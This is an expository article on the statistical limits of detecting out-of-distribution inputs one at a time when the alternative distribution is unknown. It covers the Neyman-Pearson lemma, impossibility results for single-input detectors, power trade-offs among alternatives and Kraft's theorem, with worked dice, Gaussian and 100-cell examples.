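# Limits on detecting out-of-distribution inputs one at a time when the alternative is unknown

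## What does it mean to test one input against a known distribution?

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding, from a single input, whether it came from the distribution a model's inputs should come from, called the in-distribution and written P, or from some other distribution. Any other distribution is called an alternative, or out-distribution in machine-learning papers, and written Q. For instance, a detector in front of a chest X-ray classifier takes one image and either passes it on or flags it. How well a detector can work depends on what its builder assumes about Q. Without any assumption about Q, no detector can guarantee better than chance performance.

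The test is mostly a safeguard against errors on unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained on handwritten digits outputs one of ten digits for any picture, and its confidence gives little warning when the picture is not a digit. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random Gaussian noise to such a classifier, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They worry that a medical model could return confident diagnoses for difficult cases that a human should have reviewed. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective*, mention self-driving cars and cybersecurity as other settings where a missed input can have severe consequences.

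### The vocabulary of a test

The problem has the form of a statistical hypothesis test. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, write it this way, with "~" standing for "comes from":

H₀: x ~ P  against  H₁: x ~ Q, for some Q other than P.

The null hypothesis, H₀, is that a single observation x came from the known distribution. Most tests of whether data fit a given distribution pool many observations. A detector that screens inputs for a classifier has to test them one at a time, because it must accept or flag each input before the classifier processes it.

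A die roll can illustrate most of the terms. Let P be a fair die, and let Q be a loaded die that shows six half the time and each other face one time in ten. Someone rolls one of the two dice once.

A *test statistic* is a function that maps the input to the number used to make the decision. For the die, the statistic is 1 for a six and 0 for any other face. The *rejection region* is the set of inputs that the test flags, here just the six, and the other five faces form the acceptance region. The *size* of the test, written α, is the probability that it flags an input from P, which is 1/6. Its *power* is the probability that it flags an input from a given Q, which is 1/2. Size depends only on P, but power depends on Q, so a power figure is meaningless unless Q is specified.

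A test that ignored the roll and flagged one input in six at random would also have size 1/6, and its power would be 1/6 against every Q. Chance performance means power equal to size. Accepting the null hypothesis proves little. Lehmann and Romano (2022), in *Uniformly Most Powerful Tests*, a chapter of their textbook on hypothesis testing, stress that a failure to reject may result from poor power as easily as from a true null hypothesis. For example, the loaded die can also roll a three.

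*Total variation distance* (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. The two dice differ most in the probability of rolling a six, so their TV is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. Since a rejection region is a set, TV is also the largest amount by which a test's power against Q can exceed its size. TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for perfectly separable ones.

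The *support* of a distribution is the region where it places probability. The support of a fair die is the faces one to six, so a seven cannot have come from it, and a test can flag sevens without increasing its size. Many distributions have no such impossible values. The support of the normal distribution, for example, is the whole number line, so no single number rules it out.

A continuous quantity has zero probability of taking any exact value, so we use a *density* instead, which is probability per unit of volume. The normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), has density 0.40 at 0 and 0.05 at 2, so an interval of width 0.01 around 0 has probability of about 0.004. A density is not a probability and can exceed 1. For example, a uniform distribution on an interval of length 0.1 has density 10 throughout the interval.

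Most tests flag an input when the statistic passes a threshold, and moving the threshold trades size against power. The *AUROC* is the area under the curve of power against size, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. It is also the probability that a random input from Q scores higher on the statistic than a random input from P, with ties counting half, an interpretation Hendrycks and Gimpel also use. In the dice example, the loaded die shows a six and the fair one does not with probability 5/12, and the scores tie with probability 1/2, so the AUROC is 5/12 + 1/4 = 2/3.

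### The best test when Q is known

Early significance tests did not specify an alternative distribution Q. The French mathematician Bertrand, for example, asked whether a tight group of stars formed a real system. The usual method was to compute how probable such closeness would be if the stars lay at random, and to treat a very small probability as evidence against chance. Bertrand doubted that any test of this kind could be reliable. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, partly agreed. The angle between two stars varies continuously, so every exact angle has probability zero, and improbability under a hypothesis cannot by itself be evidence against it. They proposed instead to look for rules of behaviour that are seldom wrong in the long run, and to compare them by how often each accepts the hypothesis when a specific alternative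 is true.

Testing a null hypothesis against a class of alternatives was new. In *Neyman and the Theory of Statistical Inference*, Bartlett recounts that R. A. Fisher tended to discuss significance tests in terms of the null hypothesis alone. Pearson got the idea of including alternatives from a letter by the statistician W. S. Gosset, dated 11 May 1926.

The result is the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Suppose P has density p, Q has density q, and the builder of the test knows both. The *likelihood ratio* of an input is q(x)/p(x). Among all tests of size α, the one with the highest power against Q flags x when

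q(x)/p(x) > k,

with k set so that the size comes out at α.

Lehmann and Romano explain the lemma by comparing the choice of which inputs to flag to shopping on a budget of α. Each input's price is its probability under P, and its value is its probability under Q. The shopper gets the most value by buying the inputs with the highest ratio of value to price first. For the dice, the six has ratio 3 and every other face has ratio 0.6, so the six comes first. If α is only 0.05, flagging every six would exceed the budget, so the optimal test flags a six 30% of the time, for a size of 0.05 and a power of 0.15. Continuous distributions rarely need this kind of randomisation.

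The proof takes a few lines. Let R be the rejection region of the likelihood ratio test and S any other region whose size is no larger. Inputs that are in R but not in S have q > kp, and inputs that are in S but not in R have q ≤ kp. Inputs in both regions cancel. Hence

power(R) − power(S) ≥ k × [size(R) − size(S)] ≥ 0.

As a corollary, whenever Q differs from P, the best test has power strictly above its size, so for any specified alternative there is a test that beats chance.

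### Three tests of one number

Let P be N(0,1) and Q be N(2,1), the same bell curve shifted two units to the right, and fix the size at 0.05. The likelihood ratio is exp(2x − 2), which increases with x, so flagging inputs with high ratios is the same as flagging large values of x. The threshold is 1.645, because an input from P exceeds it with probability 0.05. An input from Q exceeds it with probability 0.64, which is the highest power any test of this size can have against this Q with one observation.

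If the builder had expected N(−2,1) instead, the ratio would fall as x increases, and the lemma would give the mirror-image test, which flags numbers below −1.645. This test has power 0.64 against N(−2,1) but only about 0.0001 against N(2,1). Flagging 5% of inputs at random has power 0.05 against either alternative, which is several hundred times higher than the test's power against N(2,1).

A builder who doesn't know which side to expect might put half the test's size, 0.025, in each tail and flag anything beyond 1.96 in either direction. The test then has power 0.52 against each alternative.

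| Test of size 0.05 | Flags x when | Power against N(2,1) | Power against N(−2,1) | AUROC against N(2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper tail | x > 1.645 | 0.64 | 0.0001 | 0.92 |
| Two-sided | x < −1.96 or x > 1.96 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Lower tail | x < −1.645 | 0.0001 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

All three tests use the same exact knowledge of P. Lehmann and Romano draw the general conclusion from this normal model that no test is most powerful against alternatives on both sides. The lower-tail test's AUROC of 0.08 means it ranks inputs almost exactly backwards. The textbook section *Power of a test and Neyman–Pearson's Lemma* plots the power of the same three tests across a range of means and shows the same pattern, with each one-sided test's power dropping below its size on the wrong side. The two-sided test performs nearly as well as each one-sided test on that test's good side, so it loses little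 in one dimension, where there are only two directions to cover.

Even for the best entry in the table, only about 11% of the inputs that the upper-tail test flags are out-of-distribution if one input in a hundred comes from N(2,1) and the rest from P. The AUROC of 0.92 does not reflect this because it does not depend on how common each source is. Hendrycks and Gimpel report a second measure, based on precision, for that reason.

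### How the problem came to be posed without an alternative

Machine learning took up the question for practical reasons. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, addressed the problem that industrial users could not show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He treated novel inputs as an important source of error, proposed a quantitative measure of novelty, and tried it on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, describe his rule as a one-sided threshold on log-likelihood, which flags any input that has low density under a fitted model of P. For N(0,1), this is the two-sided test in the table, because density falls off equally in both directions.

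Flagging inputs where p(x) is low is attractive because it requires only P, but it still assumes a particular Q. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, pointed out that this rule is equivalent to flagging inputs where 1/p(x) is high, which is the likelihood ratio test for a Q with constant density. The rule is therefore optimal if novelties are spread evenly over the input space. They warned that it can perform arbitrarily badly when Q is far from uniform and still overlaps P substantially, and they thought most work on novelty detection had implicitly assumed a uniform Q.

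The term "out-of-distribution detection" is more recent. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining it and with turning existing datasets into tests for it. They asked whether one can predict that a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data. This question does not specify Q, but an experiment requires one, so they chose several. Their statistic was the highest class probability that the classifier gave to an input, and they treated low values as suspicious. For one digit classifier, the AUROC was 0.99 against uniform noise, 0.96 against handwritten characters and 0.85 against typeface characters. A part-of-speech tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* text reached 0.80 against tweets but only 0.61 against weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire. For each model, the statistic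 and P stayed the same and only Q changed, so a detector has a separate AUROC for each alternative.

Bergamin and colleagues argue that the field should treat detection explicitly as hypothesis testing, partly because this gives control over the false positive rate. They call testing a single observation the hardest setting.

### Three kinds of ignorance

A detector may do badly because its builder does not know P, because its builder does not know Q, or because one observation carries too little information. These causes have different remedies, but discussions of failed detectors often do not distinguish between them.

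In practice, builders estimate P from training data, and the estimate is never exact. Suppose the true P is N(0,1) but the builder believes its mean is 0.5. The upper-tail threshold moves from 1.645 to 2.145, the test's actual size drops from 0.05 to 0.016, and its power against N(2,1) falls from 0.64 to 0.44. More data or a better model corrects this error.

Having only one observation is a separate limitation, which remains even when the builder knows both distributions perfectly. N(0,1) and N(2,1) overlap, with a total variation distance of 0.68, so one number is not always enough to tell which distribution it came from. Four numbers from the same source would raise the power of the upper-tail test from 0.64 to 0.99, because their average has half the standard deviation of a single number.

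Not knowing Q accounts for the difference between 0.64 and 0.0001 in the table, and it also underlies the limits on single-input detection. A builder who knows P exactly still has to pick a rejection region, and samples from P contain no information about which tail the out-of-distribution inputs will fall in. Zhang and colleagues isolate this problem by letting the test statistic use the exact density of P, which removes estimation error. They prove that, except in degenerate cases, every such statistic still does no better than chance against some alternatives.

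## Why does every test miss some alternatives?

A test statistic usually gives the same value to many different inputs, and a test based on it treats those inputs alike. For example, the die test that flags only sixes does not distinguish a one from a four. Suppose someone loads a die so that it shows a six one time in six and a one the rest of the time. Anyone who watched a few rolls would notice, but the test flags this die's rolls with probability 1/6, exactly as it flags a fair die's. Its power therefore equals its size, which is chance performance, even though the total variation distance between the two dice is 2/3.

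Zhang and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that almost every statistic φ has this weakness, including one computed from the exact density of P. If, with positive probability under P, φ takes a value that several different inputs from P share, then there is a distribution Q, different from P, against which every test based on φ has power equal to its size.

"Every test based on φ" includes every threshold on φ and rules that flag a middle range of values or several separate ranges. The curve of power against size is therefore the diagonal, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

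### Changing the inputs but not the statistic

The proof treats a draw from P as happening in two stages. The first stage draws a value t of the statistic, and the second draws an input x from among the inputs with φ(x) = t. In densities,

p(x) = p(t) × p(x | t), where t = φ(x).

A test based on φ uses only t. The proof therefore keeps the first stage as it is and alters the second.

Take a value t that several inputs share. Among those inputs, choose a group A whose conditional probability a, given t, is strictly between 0 and 1. Then pick a number λ between 0 and 1, multiply the density inside A by λ, and rescale so that the total is 1 again:

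q(x | t) = λ p(x | t) / C inside A,

q(x | t) = p(x | t) / C outside A,

C = λa + (1 − a).

The alternative is q(x) = p(t) × q(x | t), where q(x | t) differs from p(x | t) for every t in a set of values that has positive probability and equals p(x | t) for all other values.

This Q differs from P because the group A now has conditional probability λa/C, which is less than a. The statistic, however, has the same distribution under both, because the first stage did not change. So for any set F of values that a test flags,

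power = Q(φ(x) in F) = P(φ(x) in F) = size.

On the die, faces one to five share the value 0. Let A be the face one, so a = 1/5, and let λ = 1/2. Then C = 0.9, and the new die shows a one with probability about 0.09, each face from two to five with probability about 0.19, and a six with probability 1/6 as before.

If λ is above 0, Q places probability exactly where P does, so it never produces an input that P rules out. Keeping λ above 0 is convenient for the proof, but Q can be much further from P than the last example suggests. Taking A as the faces two to five and setting λ to 0 gives the die that shows only ones and sixes.

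### Two alternatives that log-density misses

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the proposition with the most common statistic, log p(x). Let P be a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, which means that an input is a pair of independent N(0,1) numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its density is

p(x) = (1/2π) exp(−r²/2), where r² = x₁² + x₂².

The density depends only on r, the distance from the origin, so all points on a circle around the origin have the same log p. The probability that r exceeds c is exp(−c²/2). Setting this to 0.05 gives c = 2.45, so the low-density test of size 0.05 flags points more than 2.45 from the origin.

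The low-density test has power 0.05 against two alternatives, Q and R. A sample from Q is a point drawn from P, with the sign of x₂ flipped if the two coordinates have opposite signs, which moves points in the second and fourth quadrants into the third and first. A sample from R is a point drawn from P and moved around its circle centered on the origin to the diagonal line x₁ = x₂. Neither operation changes the distance from the origin, so log p has the same distribution under P, Q and R.

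Tests built for these alternatives do better. Reflecting the points doubles the density in the first and third quadrants and leaves nothing in the other two, so the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) is 2 where the signs agree and 0 where they differ. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best test flags only points whose signs agree, so its power is twice its size, or 0.10 at size 0.05. These points all have the same ratio, so it does not matter which of them the test flags, and it could flag each with probability 0.10. The test is still weak because half of P's own points have agreeing signs. To reach power 1, a test has to flag every point whose signs agree, which gives it a size of 0.5.

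R is much easier to detect. A line has no area, so the diagonal has probability 0 under P and probability 1 under R. A test that flags only the points on the diagonal therefore has size 0 and power 1. To reach size 0.05, it can also flag 5% of all other points at random. The total variation distance between P and R is 1, but log p still has an AUROC of 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues compare a statistic to a one-dimensional projection, because a single marginal does not show every difference between two multivariate distributions. Q is an example. Each coordinate on its own is still N(0,1) under Q, and only the relationship between the coordinates changes, so a test that looks only at x₁ or only at x₂ misses the difference.

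Both alternatives are artificial, but a test can also do badly against alternatives that only roughly preserve its statistic's distribution. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are readings from two independent sensors, and a wiring fault copies the first reading into both channels. Every faulty input then has x₁ = x₂, so r² = 2x₁². The low-density test flags a faulty input only when x₁ is beyond ±1.73, which has probability 0.08. More generally, a test's power can differ from its size by at most the total variation distance between the statistic's distributions under P and under the alternative. For log p and the wiring fault, this distance is about 0.20. Comparing the two readings would reveal the fault every time.

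The table gives the power of four tests against Q, R, the wiring fault, and a copy of P shifted ten units along the first axis.

| Test of size 0.05 | Q | R | Wiring fault | Shifted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low density (r > 2.45) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| First coordinate beyond ±1.96 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Built for Q | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Built for R | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

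The test built for R perfectly detects both alternatives on the diagonal but performs at chance on the shifted copy, which almost any other detector would catch.

Processing log p further does not recover what it leaves out. Zhang and colleagues consider a typicality test, which flags inputs whose log-density is far from its average in either direction. The test computes its statistic from log p alone, so it also has power equal to size against Q and R. This argument holds only if log p has the same distribution under P and the alternative, which an AUROC of 0.5 does not guarantee. For example, suppose an alternative places all its points at a distance of 1.18 from the origin, the median distance under P. Half of P's points lie farther out and half closer in, so log p has an AUROC of 0.5. But a test that flags a narrow band of log-densities around the value at that distance would catch every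 point from this alternative at a small size.

Discrete distributions have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that if P gives several elements the same probability, an alternative can move their total probability onto any subset of them without changing the distribution of log p. For example, all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 fair coin tosses are equally likely, so log p is constant. No threshold on log p can therefore separate a fair coin from a faulty machine that produces heads every time. A test that flags only the all-heads sequence would have power 1 against this machine and size 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

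### Statistics that identify the input

Proposition 1 assumes non-degeneracy, which means that, for a set of statistic values with positive probability, knowing the value leaves the input uncertain. The Gaussian example meets this condition because the statistic only determines which circle the input is on. For N(0,1) on the line, log p meets it because x and −x have the same density. The two-sided test from the earlier example therefore has power 0.05 against the absolute value of a normal variable, even though that absolute value is never negative.

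The condition fails when the statistic is one-to-one. For example, if inputs are real numbers and the statistic is x itself, any Q that gives the statistic the same distribution as P must equal P. Log-density can also be one-to-one. The density of an exponential distribution falls steadily as x increases from zero, so each density value belongs to a single input.

A score can give every input a different value even when inputs have several dimensions. For example, interleaving the decimal digits of two coordinates gives a single number from which both can be recovered. The comparison with a projection is therefore only an intuition, and the proposition needs its assumption. Practical detectors almost certainly satisfy it, though. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image takes 24,576 bits to store, while a 32-bit score has only about four billion possible values. If P spreads its probability over more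 images than that, some of them must share a score.

A more direct argument also covers one-to-one statistics. It starts from the rejection region, however the builder chose it. For any set B inside the acceptance region with P(B) > 0, let the alternative be P restricted to B, which has density p(x)/P(B) inside B and 0 elsewhere. We can sample from it by drawing from P until an input lands in B and keeping that input.

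The test accepts everything in B, so its power against this alternative is 0. The two distributions differ most on B itself, which has probability 1 under the alternative and P(B) under P, so

TV = 1 − P(B).

Shrinking B moves the alternative further from P, and the power stays at 0. Suppose P is N(0,1), the test flags x beyond ±1.96, and B is the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. Then P(B) is about 0.08, and the total variation distance is about 0.92. A failed sensor that reports values near zero would look like this. A test of size 0.05 aimed at B could flag 63% of these inputs, but the two-sided test flags none.

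The restriction argument gives a worse result than chance, but only for a fixed rejection region, whereas Proposition 1 gives a single alternative that defeats the test at every threshold on the statistic. The upper-tail rule x > 1.645 also has power 0 against B, but lowering the threshold to −0.1 would raise the power to 1 and the size to 0.54. If the statistic is x itself, any distribution for which power equals size at every threshold must be P, so no single alternative can defeat every threshold in this way.

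A builder may reasonably not want to flag the inputs in B, whatever their source, because they look ordinary. A reading of 0.05, for example, is among the most likely under N(0,1). But this choice assumes something about which alternatives matter. Zhang and colleagues claim impossibility only when there is no such assumption, and in practice they advise stating one.

### Power that never falls below size

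A test that flags inputs at random has power equal to its size against every alternative, so its power is never zero. A better test would keep this guarantee and also beat chance against some alternatives.

Let f(x) be the probability that a test flags input x. Under P, the average of f is the size α. Unless f equals α almost everywhere under P, it must be below α on some set B with positive probability, since otherwise its average would exceed α. Restricting P to B gives an alternative against which the test's power is below α. So no test can guarantee power above α against every alternative, and a test that guarantees power α must give almost every input from P the same probability α of being flagged.

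Statisticians call a test *unbiased* if it rejects with probability at most α under the null hypothesis and at least α under every alternative (*Testing*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Washington). Random flagging is always unbiased, so the question is whether any test that uses the data is unbiased too.

*On the Existence of Unbiased Hypothesis Tests* (McCormack, 2025) gives a condition for when a non-trivial unbiased test exists for data that fall into a finite number of categories. With n observations, such a test exists exactly when some non-constant polynomial of degree at most n in the category probabilities is never positive on the null hypothesis and never negative on the alternatives. Polynomials appear because the power of a test on such data is a polynomial in those probabilities.

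With one observation, the polynomial must be linear. A coin shows why this is too restrictive. Let P be a fair coin, and let π be the probability of heads under the alternative. A test that flags heads 10% of the time and never flags tails has power 0.10π. This is 0.05 for the fair coin, 0.08 for a coin with π = 0.8, and 0.02 for a coin with π = 0.2. The power of any other test on one toss is also linear in π. If it equals α at π = 1/2, it is either constant or below α on one side of 1/2.

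The same geometry applies to any number of categories, as long as P gives each one positive probability. If P gives a category zero probability, a test can flag it without adding false alarms. For example, a detector that flags sevens and otherwise flags at random never has power below its size against any die, but it is no better than chance against dice that only land on one to six.

### Several alternatives with the same scores

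The construction behind Proposition 1 produces many alternatives for the same statistic. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) use this to extend the result, proving under the same non-degeneracy assumption that there are two distributions, Q₁ and Q₂, that differ from P and from each other but give the statistic the same distribution as P does. The score therefore cannot distinguish P, Q₁ and Q₂ from one another.

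Their proof splits the inputs that share a value t into two groups, A and B. Q₁ reduces the probability of A by the factor λ, and Q₂ reduces the probability of B. In the die example, where A is the one and λ = 1/2, a one has probability 0.09 under Q₁ and 0.28 under Q₂, and a six has probability 1/6 under both. Q and R in the Gaussian example are another such pair. The mathematical step is small, since varying λ in the original proof already gives infinitely many alternatives.

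The extension matters after an alarm because, as Jaziri and colleagues note, some flagged inputs are corrupted and should be thrown away, while others come from new classes that a model ought to learn. They tested existing detectors on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, using five kinds of out-of-distribution images, namely adversarially altered photographs, mirrored photographs, photographs with a fifth of the pixels blacked out, butterflies, and handwritten digits. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the known classes, had an average AUROC of 0.84. But a small neural network trained to identify the kind of image from that distance was right only 50% of the time. For a detector based on the classifier's energy score, a summary of its raw outputs, the figures were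 0.82 and 43%.

The proposition does not describe these detectors, because their scores separate the five kinds from P fairly well and the accuracy is above the 20% that guessing would give among five equally common kinds. The experiment better supports the weaker claim that different shifts often produce heavily overlapping scores.

Jaziri and colleagues attribute the problem to compressing an input into one number, so they use many. Their method, DISC, adds noise to an image at several levels, has a diffusion model remove it, and records several measures of the difference between the noisy and denoised versions. With ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, as the in-distribution, accuracy at identifying five kinds of shift was 62% with DISC, against 34% when the network received the scores of all the existing detectors together. On CIFAR-10 both approaches reached 71%, so most of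 the gain there came from having several scores, whichever method supplied them.

Using more numbers shrinks the set of alternatives that leave them all unchanged, because an alternative has to preserve them jointly. But the proof of Proposition 1 still applies to a list of numbers if different inputs share the same list. A detector also has to either flag or accept each input. That decision is a statistic with only two values, so many inputs share each value even if the detector computed a thousand measurements first. For detection, DISC uses an algorithm to reduce its measurements to one anomaly score, and its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.83, slightly below the Mahalanobis detector's. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) similarly combines three signals into one score because an adversarial shift can preserve any single signal.

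### No alternative defeats every test

All of these results show that for every test, there is an alternative that it misses. The missed alternative depends on the test, and some other test can detect it.

By a corollary to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best test against any Q other than P has power above its size. *Testing* proves this by comparing the best test with random flagging, whose power equals its size, α. If the best test had no more power than random flagging, random flagging would also be a best test. By the lemma, every best test must flag all inputs with q(x) > k p(x) and accept all inputs with q(x) < k p(x). Random flagging does neither, so q(x) would have to equal k p(x) everywhere. Both densities integrate to 1, so k would be 1 and Q would equal P.

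Flagging points on the diagonal catches R, flagging values near zero catches the restricted normal distribution, and flagging ones catches the die that shows only ones and sixes. Each of these tests is easy to find once somebody has described the alternative. But a detector's builder has to choose the rejection region before anyone or anything produces the out-of-distribution inputs.

For this reason, Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing two test statistics is only useful once researchers have fixed the family of alternatives.

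## How must a test divide its power among alternatives?

The restriction argument gives an alternative that a given test misses, but it does not relate the test's loss on that alternative to its gains on others. An identity about averages relates the two.

Take alternatives Q₁, …, Qₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ that sum to 1, and suppose that the weighted mixture of the alternatives equals P:

w₁Q₁ + … + wₙQₙ = P.

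Then every test of size α satisfies

w₁ × power₁ + … + wₙ × powerₙ = α,

where powerᵢ is the test's power against Qᵢ. To prove it, let f(x) be the probability that the test flags input x. The power against Qᵢ is the integral of f(x)qᵢ(x). Multiplying by the weights and adding gives the integral of f(x) × [w₁q₁(x) + … + wₙqₙ(x)]. The bracket is p(x), so the total is the integral of f(x)p(x), which is α. The proof uses only the linearity of expectation.

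To interpret the identity, suppose someone picks alternative i with probability wᵢ and then draws one input from it. The input has exactly the distribution P, so any test flags it with probability α.

A test with power above α against some of these alternatives must therefore have power below α against others. Zhang and colleagues write that all single-input statistics trade off power between out-distributions. Their Proposition 1 shows only that each statistic performs at chance against some alternative, but the identity gives the size of the trade-off.

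### A hundred cells

Let P be uniform over 100 cells, like a machine that should print each number from 1 to 100 equally often. Alternative Qᵢ is P restricted to cell i, as if the machine were stuck and always printed i. Each alternative is at total variation distance 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 from P. Mixing all 100 alternatives with equal weights gives P, so any test's average power against them equals its size, and at size 0.05 its 100 powers add up to 5.

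A test can divide this total in many ways. It can flag every number in five cells, which gives power 1 against five alternatives and 0 against the other 95. It can flag every number with probability 0.05, which gives power 0.05 against all 100. It can also flag each number in ten cells with probability 0.5, which gives power 0.5 against ten alternatives and 0 against the other 90. No test of size 0.05 has power of at least 0.5 against more than ten alternatives. More generally, if a test has size α, the alternatives against which it has power β or more have a total weight of at most α/β.

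Someone who knows that the machine can get stuck only at 37 can flag 37 and no other number. This test has power 1 and size 0.01, so one printed number is enough to detect any single known alternative almost perfectly. The builder also knows P exactly, and is missing only the knowledge of which number to flag.

The same averaging applies to the AUROC of a fixed score, because the probability that an input from Q scores higher than one from P is also linear in Q. The weighted average of the AUROC over the alternatives is therefore the AUROC of P against itself, which is 0.5. For example, if the score is the printed number, the AUROC is 0.995 against Q₁₀₀, 0.495 against Q₅₀ and 0.005 against Q₁. A detector can have an excellent AUROC on several test sets while this average stays at 0.5.

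### Some alternatives cost less than others

When the weights are unequal, the same gain in power uses more of the test's size against a heavily weighted alternative than against a lightly weighted one. Suppose P is N(0,1), which places 5% of its probability above 1.645. P is then a mixture of its upper tail, with weight 0.05, and the rest, with weight 0.95. A test that rejects above 1.645 has power 1 against the first part and 0 against the second, so its size is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. Full power against the upper tail uses all of that size, but full power against only the part of P above 3 would use only 0.0013. A builder can therefore get full power against many alternatives if they all lie where P places little probability.

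The cost of detecting one alternative also falls on a specific other one. Suppose q(x) is never more than M times p(x), for some M above 1. Then P is a mixture of Q, with weight 1/M, and a second distribution Q′, which is what remains of P after removing Q's share. A test with power π against Q has power

(Mα − π)/(M − 1)

against Q′. In the earlier Gaussian example, reflecting the points doubled the density where the two coordinates have the same sign, so M is 2, and Q′ contains only points whose signs differ. The test built for Q had size 0.05 and power 0.10. Its power against Q′ is therefore 0.

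Some alternatives cannot have positive weight in such a mixture. N(2,1) is one, because the ratio of its density to that of N(0,1) is exp(2x − 2), which has no upper limit. The identity therefore allows the two-sided test at size 0.05 to have power 0.52 against both N(2,1) and N(−2,1). In exchange, the test loses power against alternatives concentrated near zero, such as the failed sensor from the previous section.

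### The best guarantee

A builder who does not know which alternative will occur may want the highest power that a test of a given size can guarantee against all of them, called the *minimax power* of the family of alternatives. If some mixture of the alternatives equals P, then a test's average power, weighted as in the mixture, equals its false-alarm rate under P. Its lowest power cannot exceed that average, so no test of size α guarantees power above α. Flagging inputs at random with probability α achieves this bound, so the minimax power is α.

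Requiring the alternatives to be far from P does not help. With a million cells instead of 100, each alternative would be at distance 0.999999 from P, and their equal mixture would still be P. The same construction works for any continuous distribution, because it can be divided into cells of arbitrarily small probability. So considering only alternatives at distance 0.99 or more still leaves a family with minimax power α. Janssen proved a related limit for larger samples.

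The power a test can guarantee against every alternative depends on how close mixtures of the alternatives come to P. Kraft published the general theorem in 1955 and credited it to Lucien Le Cam. *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) states it for a set of null distributions and a set of alternatives that all have densities relative to one base measure, meaning one notion of volume. The theorem uses the *convex hull* of each set, which consists of all weighted mixtures of finitely many of its members. For any ε ≥ 0, there is a test whose lowest power over the alternatives exceeds its highest size over the nulls by more than ε if and only if the total variation distance between the two convex hulls is more than ε.

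With a single known P, the largest possible gap between guaranteed power and size is therefore the distance from P to the convex hull of the alternatives. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, write the condition with 2ε instead of ε, which fits a convention where distances run from 0 to 2.

In the 100-cell example, this distance changes when the builder can rule out some alternatives. Suppose the machine can only get stuck at one of k known numbers. The best test of size 0.05 then divides its total power of 5 equally among the k candidates, up to a maximum of 1 each.

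| Candidate cells (k) | Distance from P to each alternative | Distance from P to the convex hull | Guaranteed power at size 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0505 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1 |

Ruling out one cell allows a guarantee only slightly better than chance. The builder has to rule out 90 of the 100 cells to guarantee detection half the time. The distance to each individual alternative, in the second column, is the same in every row, so it can't be used to tell which row applies. *Power Bounds and Efficiency Loss for Asymptotically Optimal Tests in IV Regression* (2026), which applies Kraft's theorem to tests used in econometrics, likewise notes that the distance between the convex hulls is smaller than the distance between their extreme points.

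One half of the theorem follows from the averaging argument. A test's power against a mixture is the weighted average of its powers against the parts, so its lowest power over the hull equals its lowest power over the original family. Against any one distribution, a test's power exceeds its size by at most the total variation distance from the null distribution to that distribution. The test's lowest power therefore exceeds its size by at most the distance from the null distribution to the nearest mixture.

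The other half of the result is that some test reaches this limit. Larsson and colleagues derive this from a minimax theorem by treating the problem as a game in which an opponent chooses a mixture of alternatives to make the gap small and the builder chooses a test to make it large. Under the theorem's conditions, the builder does as well by choosing first as by choosing after seeing the mixture. Here the opponent can choose any mixture, but other versions of the game could restrict the opponent's choices.

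For P = N(0,1) and the alternatives N(2,1) and N(−2,1), the opponent's best choice is to mix the two equally. The likelihood ratio against this mixture exceeds 1 when x is beyond ±1.34. Flagging those inputs gives power 0.74 against each alternative and size 0.18, so the gap between them is 0.57. Each alternative alone is at distance 0.68 from P, so not knowing the side reduces the largest gap from 0.68 to 0.57. The theorem gives the largest gap over all sizes, and the gap at a chosen size can be smaller. At size 0.05, the two-sided test's gap is 0.47.

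### Families that only approach P

The guarantee also fails when mixtures of the alternatives come arbitrarily close to P, even if the hull does not contain P. Ramdas and Wang give an example in which P is a fair choice between 0 and 1, and alternative Qₙ produces n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. Q₁ always produces 1, and for large n, Qₙ almost always produces 0. Each alternative is at distance 0.5 from P, and no mixture equals P, but an equal mixture of Q₁ and Qₙ approaches P as n grows.

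A test has power above α against Q₁ only if it flags the input 1 with probability above α. It has power above α against every other Qₙ only if it flags the input 0 with probability at least α, because almost all inputs from Qₙ are 0 when n is large. A test that meets both conditions has size above α, so no test of size α has power above α against every member of the family, even by an arbitrarily small margin.

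Alternatives without densities raise a different problem. Let P be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let each alternative be a sensor stuck at one value c. A finite mixture of stuck sensors produces only finitely many values, which have probability zero under P. The distance from P to the hull is therefore 1, so Kraft's condition seems to guarantee a perfect test.

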